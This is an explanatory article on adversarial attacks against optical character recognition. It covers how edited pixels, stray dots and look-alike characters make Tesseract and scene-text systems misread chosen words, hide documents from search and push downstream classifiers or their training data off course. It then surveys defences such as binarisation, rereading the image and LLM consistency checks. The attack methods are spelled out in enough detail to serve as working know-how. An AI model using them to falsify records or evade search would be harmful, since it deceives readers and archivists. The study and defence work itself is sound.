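# How small marks and changed characters make text recognition misread words and hide documents from search

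## How a page becomes searchable text

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that converts an image of text into machine-readable characters. Libraries use it on old books, banks on checks, and law firms on paper documents. A scanner produces only a picture, a grid of pixels with a brightness for each, which can't be searched for a word like "rent" until OCR supplies the characters. The document then has two versions, the picture that people read and the characters that computers search. Someone reading the picture will not normally notice if the characters are wrong.

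Poor scans and unusual typefaces often cause such errors, but people can also cause them on purpose. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, altered a small fraction of the pixels in images of printed text so that Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, output certain words as their opposites. Other researchers have used faint watermarks, single dots, added accents and look-alike letters. The steps that turn a scanned page into searchable text explain why such small edits work and why an edit that defeats one system may not affect another.

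### From the scan to a line of text

Suppose a landlord's agent types a one-page letter containing the sentence "Rents will increase in May", and an archivist scans it to a PDF. The file contains a picture of the letter but no text, so the archivist needs optical character recognition (OCR) to make it searchable. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that programs that only extract text already in a file fail completely on true scans.

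In the usual process Song and Shmatikov describe, layout analysis first finds the regions of the page that contain text. The software straightens the page if it was scanned at an angle, cuts each region into single-line strips, and scales each strip to resemble those used to train the recogniser. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. According to the documentation of OCRmyPDF, a free program that adds OCR text to PDFs, Tesseract may fail to recognise two columns and try to join the text across them. The sentences can then be wrong even if every letter is right. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) proposes a score that separates layout mistakes from misread characters.

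Many systems also binarise the page, turning every pixel pure black or pure white. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the cut-off might be 0.5. If someone darkens a patch of blank paper from 0.95 to 0.90, it still becomes white, as it would have without the edit. But darkening a grey pixel at the edge of a letter from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it black, even though the original change was too small to see. Binarisation therefore removes most faint edits and magnifies the few that cross the cut-off. Early versions of Tesseract accepted only binary images. The neural network in later versions takes greyscale images of text lines, so faint greys can reach it.

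Generative OCR models handle layout and recognition in one network instead of in separate steps, writing out a whole page token by token. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) presents this as a fix for errors that pass from one stage to the next. However, *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), a paper on newer models, describes multi-step pipelines as still widely adopted.

### One letter at a time, or a whole line

Older OCR systems isolate each letter and then classify it. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes one such system, Tesseract, as Hewlett-Packard's laboratories developed it. The program traces the outline of each connected patch of ink, which Smith calls a blob, and sorts the blobs into lines. While finding the lines, it sets aside blobs much smaller than a typical letter, since these are most likely punctuation, accents or dirt. It then puts the small blobs back, and one that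 overlaps a letter by at least half its width joins that letter. This keeps the accent on an "é", but presumably it also makes a speck in the right place part of a letter.

Next, when the program has low confidence in a word, it chops the blob with the lowest confidence at hollows in its outline, in case two letters have run together. It then tries joining fragments, in case one letter has broken apart. A classifier compares short stretches of outline with stored letter shapes, and a small dictionary component helps choose among the candidate words. On four sets of test pages, Smith reported errors in 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of characters and, leaving out very common words such as "the", in 2.6 to 5.0 per cent of words.

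All of this depends on cutting the line into letters correctly. If "rn" reaches the classifier as a single shape, the classifier will probably read it as "m", however well it recognises single letters. Systems that take in a whole line avoid this problem because they never cut it into letters. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) describes an influential design. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as strokes and curves, turn the image of the line into a row of feature vectors running from left to right. Recurrent layers then process the row in both directions and produce a probability for every character at each position. This lets the letters on either side affect how the network classifies each one. For example, the paper notes that the letters in "il" are easier to tell apart by comparing their heights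 than by looking at each one alone.

Tesseract now works roughly this way. Its network produces a list of probabilities, covering 111 possible outputs, for every three pixels of width. A strip 900 pixels wide yields 300 lists for a line that may hold sixty letters, so the program has to work out which lists go with which letter.

### Scoring a line with CTC

*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced a training method, CTC, that lets a network read a line of text without being told where each letter lies. CTC adds one symbol to the ordinary characters, the blank, which means "no new letter here" and is different from the space between words. An alignment assigns one symbol to each position in the line. To turn an alignment into text, the software merges consecutive repeats of a symbol and then deletes the blanks. A doubled letter therefore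 needs a blank between its two copies, or "hello" would come out as "helo".

Take the target "at", three positions, and an alphabet of a, t and the blank, written here as a dash. Five alignments produce the target:

aat, att, a–t, –at, at–

In the first the two a's merge, in the second the two t's do, and in the other three the blank drops out. Suppose the network is completely undecided and gives each symbol a probability of 1/3 at every position. Each alignment then has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and the likelihood of "at" is the sum over all five, 5/27, or about 0.185. In general, for an image $x$ and a target text $t$,

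$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(a^i \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the set of valid alignments and $M$ the number of positions. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this likelihood. Here it is −ln(5/27), about 1.69.

Suppose the network now assigns a probability of 0.8 to "a" at the first position, to the blank at the second and to "t" at the third, with 0.1 for each of the other symbols. The alignment a–t contributes 0.512 and the other four add 0.144, so the loss for "at" falls to 0.42. Training adjusts the network's parameters, over millions of images, to reduce the loss for the correct text.

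Listing every alignment is practical only in very small cases. The formula in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the five alignments above, but about 2 × 10^40 for a text of fifty letters over a hundred positions. In practice, a program merges alignments that have reached the same point in the text and keeps one running sum for them, which makes the calculation fast.

The last step is decoding, in which the software picks the text to output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each position. It is quick, but it can miss the most probable text, because a text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments. In Hannun's example, the alignment bbb is more probable than either aaa or aa–, but those two both collapse to "a", and their combined probability exceeds that of bbb. Tesseract uses beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at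 each position and adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text.

Some systems also use a dictionary. Shi and colleagues' design can look up dictionary words close to the first reading and choose the most likely one. This corrects a misreading like "inorease", but it doesn't protect against one like "decrease", which is itself a dictionary word.

### The text layer and its errors

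The decoded characters are stored in the PDF as a text layer behind the visible page, which search and copying use. OCRmyPDF puts each word beneath the page image, at the position where the word appears. A person who drags the mouse across "increase" on the screen selects whatever characters lie under the picture of that word.

How wrong can a text layer be? The usual measure starts from edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The character error rate divides that number by the length of the true text. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) writes it as

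$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

with $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and $N$ characters in the true text. It can exceed 100 per cent if the software invents enough text.

Two substitutions, i to d and n to e, turn "increase" into "decrease", so a reader of the landlord's letter would think rents were going down. If the letter runs to 2,000 characters and the OCR output has no other mistakes, its character error rate is 2/2,000, or 0.1 per cent. That is excellent by ordinary standards. The raw OCR text in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) had a mean character error rate of 9.9 per cent in English, 5.2 per cent in French and 28.2 per cent in German.

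The character error rate counts errors but ignores where they fall, so it is an uncertain guide to how useful the text is, even without an attacker. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) compared two ways of training on identical lines and found that, in ten of 64 comparisons, the character error rate moved significantly one way while a syllable- or word-level rate moved the other. In a study of handwritten text recognition (HTR), *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) corrupted edited texts of Greek papyri to exact error rates between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, search kept 90 per cent of its performance up to an error rate of 5 per cent. Real recogniser errors harmed their tasks less than the same number of artificial errors, which they attribute to real errors coming in runs and leaving more of the text intact.

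If 0.1 per cent of characters are misread at random, an eight-letter word has a better than 99 per cent chance of being read correctly. But an attacker who chooses where the errors occur can put two of them in the word that matters most.

### What the query finds

A search system usually looks up the terms of a query in an index, a list of which documents contain which terms, rather than going through every document. Suppose the landlord's letter is document 1, document 2 reads "Rents will decrease in June", and document 3 reads "Wages will increase in June". Part of the index looks like this, first with perfect OCR and then with "increase" misread as "decrease" in document 1.

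| Term | Documents, with perfect OCR | Documents, after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| rents | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| wages | 3 | 3 |
| increase | 1, 3 | 3 |
| decrease | 2 | 1, 2 |

A search for documents containing both "rents" and "increase" returns the documents that appear in both words' lists. With perfect OCR, it returns document 1, the letter. If the OCR misreads "increase" as "decrease", the search returns nothing, and the letter appears in a search for "rents" and "decrease" instead. If the OCR produces "inorease", the original search still misses the letter, and the index gains a term that nobody is likely to search for.

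Exact-term matching is this strict by design, and people often want it to be. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) found that it outperformed more flexible methods on engineering drawings, where people search for a part number or "Pier-3". Many systems add a formula that ranks documents by which query terms they contain and how often, but the underlying matching is still exact. *Revise* (2026) points out that OCR errors distort these counts too, by turning valid words into misspellings.

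Fuzzy matching accepts terms within a set edit distance of the query. With a limit of one, a search for "increase" also finds "inorease" but not "decrease", which is two edits away. Raising the limit to two would return the landlord's letter to the results, along with document 2, which says the opposite of what the searcher asked for. Short words are more prone to false matches, since even a limit of one matches "rent" with "sent", "vent" and "rest". In Repushko and Chepel's papyrus experiments, longer queries still worked at higher levels of noise.

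Embedding search compares meanings rather than spellings. A model converts the query and each document into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it has learned to give related texts similar vectors. The system then returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) calls this dense retrieval. It would probably still return the misread letter for a query about rent increases, because sentences about falling and rising rents are closely related, and a searcher could then open the picture. But OCR errors can still harm this kind of search. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) improved the transcription without changing the search model, and two embedding models performed much better on pages with many figures. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) compares OCR-based search with an approach that computes the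 vectors from the page image, without using the text.

### Changing the page on purpose

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. A targeted attack forces one chosen wrong output, such as "decrease", while an untargeted attack only needs the output to be wrong. An untargeted attack is enough to hide the letter from an exact search for "increase", because a misreading such as "inorease" won't match. To mislead someone who reads the OCR output, the attacker needs a targeted attack that produces a particular word, because the reader would notice gibberish.

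An attacker's method also depends on what they know about the model. With white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's parameters, the attacker can keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image until the CTC loss for a wrong text is low, using calculus to find the direction in which to change each pixel. Training uses the same loss but adjusts the parameters, with the images fixed, until the loss for the right text is low. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, with or without confidence scores, and has to work by trial and error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, consider the most restricted case, in which a service returns only a string of text. A black-box attacker can also make the adversarial example on a different model that they can inspect and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Carlini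 and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat transfer as a well-known property of image classifiers, but Sun and colleagues think it unreliable against specialised document models.

The size of a change to an image can be measured by its L0 or L2 distance from the original. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, and L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. If one pixel turns from white to black, both equal 1. If 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01, L0 is 10,000 but L2 is still 1, because 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. On white paper, a careful reader might notice the single black dot, but nobody would see the 10,000 faint changes. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive. OCR adds a further complication, because binarisation would keep the dot and erase nearly all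 of the faint changes.

So it matters which of three places an edit acts in. The first is the image's pixels, which an attacker can change too faintly for anyone to notice. The change has to survive whatever happens to the image before recognition, and even saving it as a JPEG may destroy the change.

An edit can also change the visible marks on letters, such as a dot under an "e" or an accent on an "a". A reader sees the mark and keeps reading. Because the mark is ink like the rest of the text, it has a good chance of surviving printing, scanning and binarisation. The OCR software then has to determine whether it belongs to the letter.

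The last place where text can be altered is in its code points, the numbers by which the Unicode standard identifies characters. A digital file can contain a homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, or a zero-width character that takes up no visible space, and the page will look the same. The index can receive these characters directly from the file, without OCR, and an exact search for the ordinary spelling then fails unless the search system first converts the text back.

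A repair that works for errors introduced at one stage can be useless for errors introduced at another. Suppose the agent had sent the letter as a digital file, with a Cyrillic "а" in "increase". Printing the letter, scanning it and running OCR would very likely restore the Latin letter, since the recogniser gets only the shape. But if that "a" had an accent, the accent would be printed and scanned too, and the recogniser would still receive it.

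## Printed words read as their opposites: Tesseract, 2018

The idea of making OCR software replace a word with one the attacker chooses goes back to Song and Shmatikov. In 2018 they attacked Tesseract 4.00 alpha, a test release of the version that reads text a line at a time. They chose it partly because its design and trained parameters were both public. That release is long out of date, so the success rates against it are only of historical interest. The method still matters because later attacks build on it, and its weaknesses explain what later attackers changed.

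### Pushing an image towards a chosen text

Take a picture $x$ of the line "Rents will increase in May", and let $t'$ be the text that the attacker wants instead, "Rents will decrease in May". Song and Shmatikov look for an altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(f(x'), t') + \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x' \in [x_{\min}, x_{\max}]^p$$

Here $f$ is Tesseract's network, and $f(x')$ is its list of character probabilities for the altered picture. Lowering the first term, which contains the CTC loss for the wrong text, makes that text more probable. The second term, the squared L2 distance, keeps the picture close to the original. The constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker accepts for a lower loss. The condition at the end keeps the brightness of each of the $p$ pixels within Tesseract's valid range, −1 to 1.

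Suppose $c$ is 20 and the clean picture gives the wrong text a loss of 5, or a probability of about 0.7 per cent. Its total is 20 × 5 + 0 = 100. An altered picture with a squared distance of 9 and a loss of 0.05, or a probability of about 95 per cent, has a total of 20 × 0.05 + 9 = 10, so the search selects it over the clean one. Cutting the squared distance from 9 to 8 would then lower the total only if the loss rose by less than 0.05.

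To find such a picture, the attacker's program repeatedly moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Pixels could drift out of range along the way. Song and Shmatikov prevented this with a substitution from Carlini and Wagner's work on image classifiers. In essence, they replaced each pixel with tanh(ω), a function whose value always lies between −1 and 1, and searched over ω instead. (Their printed formula also halves the result, which would allow only half the range and is probably a misprint.)

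The constant $c$ is hard to set. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) measured the trade-off between success rate and faintness on a network designed by Shi and colleagues, using photographs of single words. They put the weight on the distance instead of the loss, so a higher weight means a fainter edit. On one set of photographs, a weight of 0.1 gave a success rate of 99.9 per cent at an average distance of 3.57. A weight of 1 gave 88.6 per cent at 1.75, and a weight of 10 gave 53.4 per cent at 0.44. Their own method adjusts the weights during the search. It succeeded every time on this set and took about 480 steps. A thorough search over fixed weights took about 2,140 steps but found fainter edits.

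Yuan and colleagues also watched attacks develop on rows of handwritten digits. The first changes appeared at the edges of the digits next to the intended error. The network's output usually aligned with the new text within 100 steps, and the remaining steps only made the edit fainter. Early on, the edit looked somewhat like the digit the attacker wanted, but by the end no person could have recognised it.

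Fooling a line reader is harder than fooling a classifier that gives a whole picture one label, because the attack must produce the right characters and the right number of them. The network also takes neighbouring letters into account. Song and Shmatikov give the example of altering the letters "in" so that "include" is read as "exclude". The same changes may not turn "internally" into "externally".

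### Choosing words that will pass

To find wrong words that would read naturally, Song and Shmatikov took pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech, so that swapping them would not introduce a grammatical error. They also had to be close in spelling, with an edit distance of at most 2 for words of up to five letters, 3 for six to nine letters, and 4 for longer words. "Hire" and "fire" are one edit apart, "increase" and "decrease" are two, and "superiority" and "inferiority" are three.

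The limit on edit distance is meant to keep the two words visually similar, so that a small change to the image is enough to cause the misreading. It does this only roughly, because replacing "i" with "l" and replacing "i" with "w" both count as one edit, though the second would take far more ink.

Replacing a word with its antonym can produce a sentence that is grammatical but absurd. "They carelessly fired the barn" becomes "They carelessly hired the barn", because "hire" is the opposite of "fire" in the sense of dismissing someone, not setting something alight. Song and Shmatikov suggest scoring the new sentence with a language model and dropping the swap if the score is very low. This would catch the barn sentence, but it might not catch one that reads well alone and clashes with its surroundings, such as a sentence beginning "I am sad that" at the start of a cheerful letter. They considered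 it difficult to check fully whether a document still made sense, and thought this might require crowd workers.

After choosing a swap, the attacker renders the document as a clean image, finds the line that contains the word, runs the search on that line alone, and puts the altered line back. Tesseract then reads all the other lines correctly.

### 120 words in 16 fonts

For the main test, Song and Shmatikov chose 120 antonym pairs and rendered the words in Arial, Courier, Georgia and Times New Roman, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. They set $c$ to 20 and ran 1,000 steps of the search for each image, using their own copy of Tesseract's network. They then gave the resulting images to Tesseract itself.

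Tesseract read 79 to 97 per cent of the altered words as their antonyms, depending on the font. The rate was above 90 per cent in 13 of the 16 fonts. Regular Courier had the lowest rate, with 95 of 120 words misread, followed by regular Times New Roman at 88 per cent. Tesseract had read at least 96 per cent of the clean words correctly in every font, so the edits caused nearly all of these errors.

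The average L2 distance ranged from 2.73 to 3.36. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so turning one pixel from black to white changes its value by 2 and adds 4 to the squared distance. A distance of 3, or 9 when squared, is therefore equivalent to fully inverting two or three pixels, although the search spreads the change over many more. In the published examples, which include "glad" read as "sad" and "overtly" as "covertly", a reader would see at most slight smudging around the letters.

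These were single words rendered by computer on a clean background. The test shows that the search works on Tesseract's network, but not whether the result would be the same in a full page or on paper.

### Two of Hillary Clinton's emails

To test whole documents, Song and Shmatikov rendered two texts from the public collection of Hillary Clinton's emails as images. One is an invitation to a dinner in Washington. The altered image looks like the original, but Tesseract reads the dinner's date as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, a 5-minute visit as 50 minutes, and the sender's name as Jerry instead of Terry. May 19 was a Tuesday that year, so anyone with a calendar could have spotted a date like "Thursday, May 18" as an error. May 21 is a Thursday, and it also falls within the sender's stated trip dates, which Tesseract still read correctly.

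The other is a statement welcoming President Obama's decision to send more troops to Afghanistan. Two edits made Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" and "increases" as "decreases", so that the United States appeared to be withdrawing forces while its allies added theirs. (The paper's prose gives this pair the other way round, but the reproduced email and output show "increase" in the image.)

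Words from the antonym list, which an attacker could try to swap, occur in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection, or 28 per cent. Those emails contain about three such words each. Not all of these swaps would be convincing, since some would produce phrases that make no sense, such as "hired barns".

Song and Shmatikov didn't test searches, but the two emails suggest what would happen in an exact-term index. A search for "Tuesday" would miss the invitation, as would a search for "Terry" if the name occurs only in the signature. The statement would be harder to hide because it also says that the allies will make a "substantial increase" in their contribution, and Tesseract read that phrase correctly. Searches for "increase" and "decrease" would therefore both find the statement, and only a search for a phrase such as "increase the numbers" would miss it. An attacker can reverse what a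 document appears to say with two edits, but has to change every occurrence of a term to hide the document from a search for it.

### Programs that read the OCR output

OCR output often goes straight to a program that sorts or scores documents, without anyone reading it. The text then doesn't need to make sense, as long as the program gives the result the attacker wants. Song and Shmatikov wrote a simple procedure for choosing which words to change. It assumes that the attacker can run the classifier and see its score for the correct answer, such as 0.91 for "this review is positive".

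For each word in the text, the procedure lists every vocabulary word within a small edit distance, tries each one with the rest of the text unchanged, and keeps the replacement that lowers the score most. It then applies these replacements one by one, starting with those that lower the score most, and stops as soon as the classifier fails. This is a greedy algorithm, because it always takes the biggest available gain and never reconsiders. Because it tests each replacement alone, it can misjudge words that matter only in combination. This is a minor problem when the classifier just adds up a weight for each word.

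One of the film reviews calls a swashbuckler "a whole lot of fun". The procedure made Tesseract read "fun" as "junk", "best" as "mess" and "world's" as "worst", and misread several small words. The classifier's score for a positive review fell from 0.91 to 0.07. Tesseract's output is partly gibberish, but the picture of the review still reads normally to a person.

They ran the procedure on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, and on newsgroup posts about atheism, religion, graphics and space. From each set, they took 250 texts on which the procedure had succeeded and made the matching images.

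| Texts | Classifier | Tesseract's success in producing the planned text | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Logistic regression on word counts | 92% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% |
| IMDB reviews | Convolutional neural network | 88.7% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% |
| Newsgroup posts | Logistic regression on word counts | 84.8% | 86.3% went to the topic the attacker chose |

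The two sentiment classifiers start at 100 per cent accuracy because the image test used only reviews that they had classified correctly at first and then misclassified after the greedy procedure changed the plain text. On ordinary test reviews they were right 78.4 and 90.1 per cent of the time. The image test therefore measures how well an attack on the text still works once the text is put into an image and read by OCR. The attacks remained very effective, even when Tesseract didn't produce exactly the planned words.

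The share of words that had to change varied widely. In IMDB reviews, replacing 1 to 2 per cent of the words lowered the score for the correct answer to below 0.01. In Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which are mostly a sentence long, replacing 30 per cent lowered it to below 0.1. Getting a post about space classified as graphics required changing about 5 per cent of its words, while getting one about religion classified as space required changing 34 per cent. Each changed word needs its own edit to the image, so a careful reader has more to notice on a heavily altered page.

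Song and Shmatikov also considered an attacker who tampers with training data. If a company trains a sentiment classifier on scanned reviews and OCR turns the praise in a five-star review into abuse, the classifier learns to associate abuse with five stars. Song and Shmatikov replaced part of the Rotten Tomatoes training set with altered texts, changing an average of 87 per cent of the words in each, and found that the retrained classifier was less accurate on the test reviews. They retrained it on the altered texts directly, without using OCR. In a separate check on 300 of these texts, images made Tesseract produce the planned text 91.3 per cent of the time, so the attack could also work through OCR. The damage would have been obvious in the OCR output but not in the images.

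Ordinary OCR errors also reduce the accuracy of language models that process the text. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data*, every model answered questions less well from raw OCR text than from a corrected version, with the steepest drop in the share of exactly correct answers.

### What the attack could not do

All these results assume that the attacker has white-box access to Tesseract's preprocessing, network and decoder, and in the last set of experiments to the classifier as well. This is realistic for open-source software, but an attacker has much less access to a company's private OCR service.

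Each edit also works only where the attacker made it, because the network reads a word in the context of its line. An altered image of "increase" that is misread in one document can't simply be pasted into another, so the attacker has to run the search again for each document.

Song and Shmatikov report that the images did not work on the older Tesseract or on GOCR, which both cut a line into single letters before classifying them. The images did not work on OCRopus either, although it reads whole lines with a recurrent network much as Tesseract 4 does. OCRopus first binarises the page, turning it black and white, and this removed almost the entire edit. A library could therefore have blocked the 2018 images by binarising its scans before running Tesseract, at least until others designed attacks to survive that step.

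Tesseract limited how much an image could be distorted, because it rejected images that seemed too noisy and output nothing. In a test on 500 images of single words, rejections became more common as the distance grew, but there was no clear threshold. Tesseract rejected one altered picture of "implicitly" at a distance of only 2.34, below the average for successful attacks. Song and Shmatikov count a rejection as a failure, which it is for someone who wants to plant a false word. But for someone who wants to hide a word from search, an empty result works as well as a wrong one, though a gap in the text layer may be easier to spot.

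Tesseract's rejection of strong edits matters most on paper, because printing and scanning blur faint ones. To get around this, Song and Shmatikov rescaled the image during the search so that the edit would work at more than one size, and reduced the CTC loss to a very small value. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, far below the 300 or so commonly used for OCR. Tesseract read the scanned word "Superiority" as "inferiority".

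The distance for that image was 14.3, about five times that of the purely digital version. The squared distance is therefore about 25 times as large, like inverting about 50 pixels instead of two or three, and the word looks dirty. The paper includes only this one word and gives no success rate for printed images. The example shows that the attack can survive printing, but Song and Shmatikov left open whether anyone could do the same to one word in a page of natural text without the reader noticing.

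### From printed pages to signs and labels

Scene text recognition systems read words in photographs, such as those on road signs and shop fronts. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked five of these systems. They describe their work as the first attempt on state-of-the-art models, but acknowledge two earlier papers, one by Song and Shmatikov and one by Yuan and colleagues. In 2018, Yuan and colleagues made a scene-text network read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS", a word that has little in common with it except length. Song and Shmatikov had to use words that looked alike, presumably in part because Tesseract tends to reject noisy images.

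Xu and colleagues covered a wider range of systems. Three of their five systems use CTC, and the other two use attention. A network with attention writes out one character at a time, drawing on a different part of the image for each and taking into account the characters it has already written. These systems have no CTC loss to minimise, so the attacker instead raises the probability of each wrong character, given the ones before it.

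Xu and colleagues also studied the possible edits to a word systematically. An attacker can insert a letter ("horse" to "hoarse"), substitute one ("horse" to "house") or delete one ("horse" to "hose"). Song and Shmatikov's examples had included an insertion ("5" to "50") and a deletion ("asymmetrical" to "symmetrical"), but they had not studied the kinds of edit separately. In their main test, Xu and colleagues substituted two characters in each word, and more than 99 per cent of the attacks succeeded for each system on each of the nine sets of images. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time and generally took fewer than ten steps.

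Transfer was still weak, with images made to fool one system fooling another between 6 and 33 per cent of the time. Images made to fool CRNN, the oldest and simplest of the five designs, transferred best, and TRBA, one of the two attention systems, was the hardest to fool with images made for another system. These rates are still higher than Song and Shmatikov achieved. All five systems take in small greyscale pictures of single words, so there is less preprocessing that could remove an edit when an image made for one system is given to another.

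Xu and colleagues then sent altered versions of 800 images to the commercial service Baidu OCR, whose parameters they did not have. They report success rates of 21 to 27 per cent. These figures probably overstate the attack's success. The published examples include "books" read as "OOKS" and "graphic" as "9raphic", which are errors but not useful words. The paper also gives no error rate for Baidu on the unaltered images, some of which were difficult photographs that it might have misread anyway.

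### More training, or a check of meaning

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. Song and Shmatikov doubted that it would work for OCR. A classifier may have ten or a thousand possible answers, but OCR can output any string of characters, so no training set could cover every wrong text an attacker might choose. They also pointed out that adversarial training usually assumes that nearly identical pictures show the same thing, which isn't true of words. Pictures of "hire" and "fire" are nearly identical, and an OCR program trained too thoroughly to ignore small changes could confuse them.

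This is an argument about completeness, and they ran no experiment to support it. Training that covers only some attacks could still make the rest harder to carry out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, a survey in Chinese, that researchers consider adversarial training the most effective defence against white-box attacks. But the successes they cite come from classifiers of single handwritten digits, which have only ten possible answers. They also warn that the training is slow and offers little protection against new kinds of attack, so their survey doesn't really answer the 2018 objection.

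The other defence is to check whether the output makes sense. Song and Shmatikov argued that having people check every document would defeat the purpose of OCR. They knew of no automated system that could do this checking, and they expected any such system to raise many false alarms and be open to attack itself. They added that checking for sense would not catch a changed date or number, because the new text makes just as much sense as the old.

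The claim that no such system exists is now out of date because of language models. *DocOCR-Eval* (2026), a method for comparing OCR programs without the correct text, includes a module that decides whether a block of OCR output is inconsistent with the rest of the document. Such a module might flag the altered statement on Afghanistan, because it praises a cut in troops as proof of the president's resolve.

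The worry about false alarms has held up better. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial documents, most of them Chinese, with planted errors such as impossible dates and contradictory figures. The best model, GPT-4o, found 79 per cent of the simplest errors, more than the human reviewers did. But only 39 per cent of its error reports in that category were correct, against 83 per cent for the humans. On errors that required reasoning across a document, its figure fell to 28 per cent. The scoring was strict, since a model also had to name the type of error. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), about three-quarters of GPT-4o's judgements on whether a document contradicted itself were correct.

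GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would very likely do better on both tests. But when attacks are rare, even a good checker can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one document in 10,000 has been altered and the checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, an archivist will have to go through about 100 false alarms for each real case.

Using a language model to repair the text, instead of only flagging it, can add new errors. Systems in the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) worked without the page image and helped most on noisy text. On text that was already accurate, they risked changing correct words. A page with one planted word carries the same risk, since everything else on it is right. In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) reduced the damage by adding a small model that accepts or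 rejects each proposed change. Even when a model knows which word is wrong, it can only guess the original without the page image. When Fonseca Cacho, in the same paper, told an 8-billion-parameter model exactly where the errors were and asked it to replace each one, the text ended up with about twice as many errors as before.

The word "decrease" in the landlord's letter may show no sign of being wrong. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, use a language model to grade how badly each OCR error misleads a reader. Their most severe grade is for an error that "reads perfectly, is false, no signal", which describes a successful antonym swap well. Their method can assign this grade only because it has the correct text to compare with, which an archive doesn't. They also found that when a general vision-language model misreads a letter in a word, the result is a real word far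 more often than chance would predict, so a plausible wrong word from such a system is weak evidence of tampering.

It makes more sense to reread the image. *DocOCR-Eval* also has a module that crops the relevant region from the page image and asks a vision-language model to read it again. Song and Shmatikov's results suggest that a second reading would have worked well against their attack. Their images did not fool OCRopus, so comparing its output with Tesseract's would very likely have exposed the altered words, including the dates and numbers that no check of meaning could catch. The two programs would also disagree over ordinary misreadings, which someone would have to sort through. An attacker who knew about both programs could look for an edit that fools them both, though it would at least have to survive OCRopus's binarisation.

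## Single dots in black-and-white scans: printed words and bank checks, 2020

OCRopus withstood the 2018 images because it turned them black and white before reading them. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) had already concluded that this step protects text recognition in general, and that adversarial examples for text were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They used the amounts on scanned checks as their example. They tested 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, each altered with grey shading that made a neural network misread it. Converting the images to black and white first raised the network's accuracy from 0 to 99.24 per cent, about the same as on clean digits.

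The attacker in that test had prepared the images for a network without binarisation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) tested an attack designed for systems that use it. The attack flips whole pixels between black and white, and binarisation does not undo those changes. Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract output a different English word for about half of the printed words they tested.

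### What binarisation stops and what it lets through

An earlier experiment on MNIST showed signs of this weakness. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many attacks on an ordinary network, a similar one with binarised input, and one adversarially trained against faint changes to every pixel. The table gives the share of digits that each network still classified correctly under the best attack they found for each digit.

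| What the attacker may change | Ordinary network | Binarised input | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Any pixels, up to an L2 distance of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| Up to 12 pixels, by any amount | 19% | 38% | 0% |

Brightness runs from 0 to 1 here, with the cut-off at 0.5. A change of 0.3 can't move a pure black or pure white pixel across the cut-off, so the attacker can flip only grey pixels. That explains the large gain in the first row.

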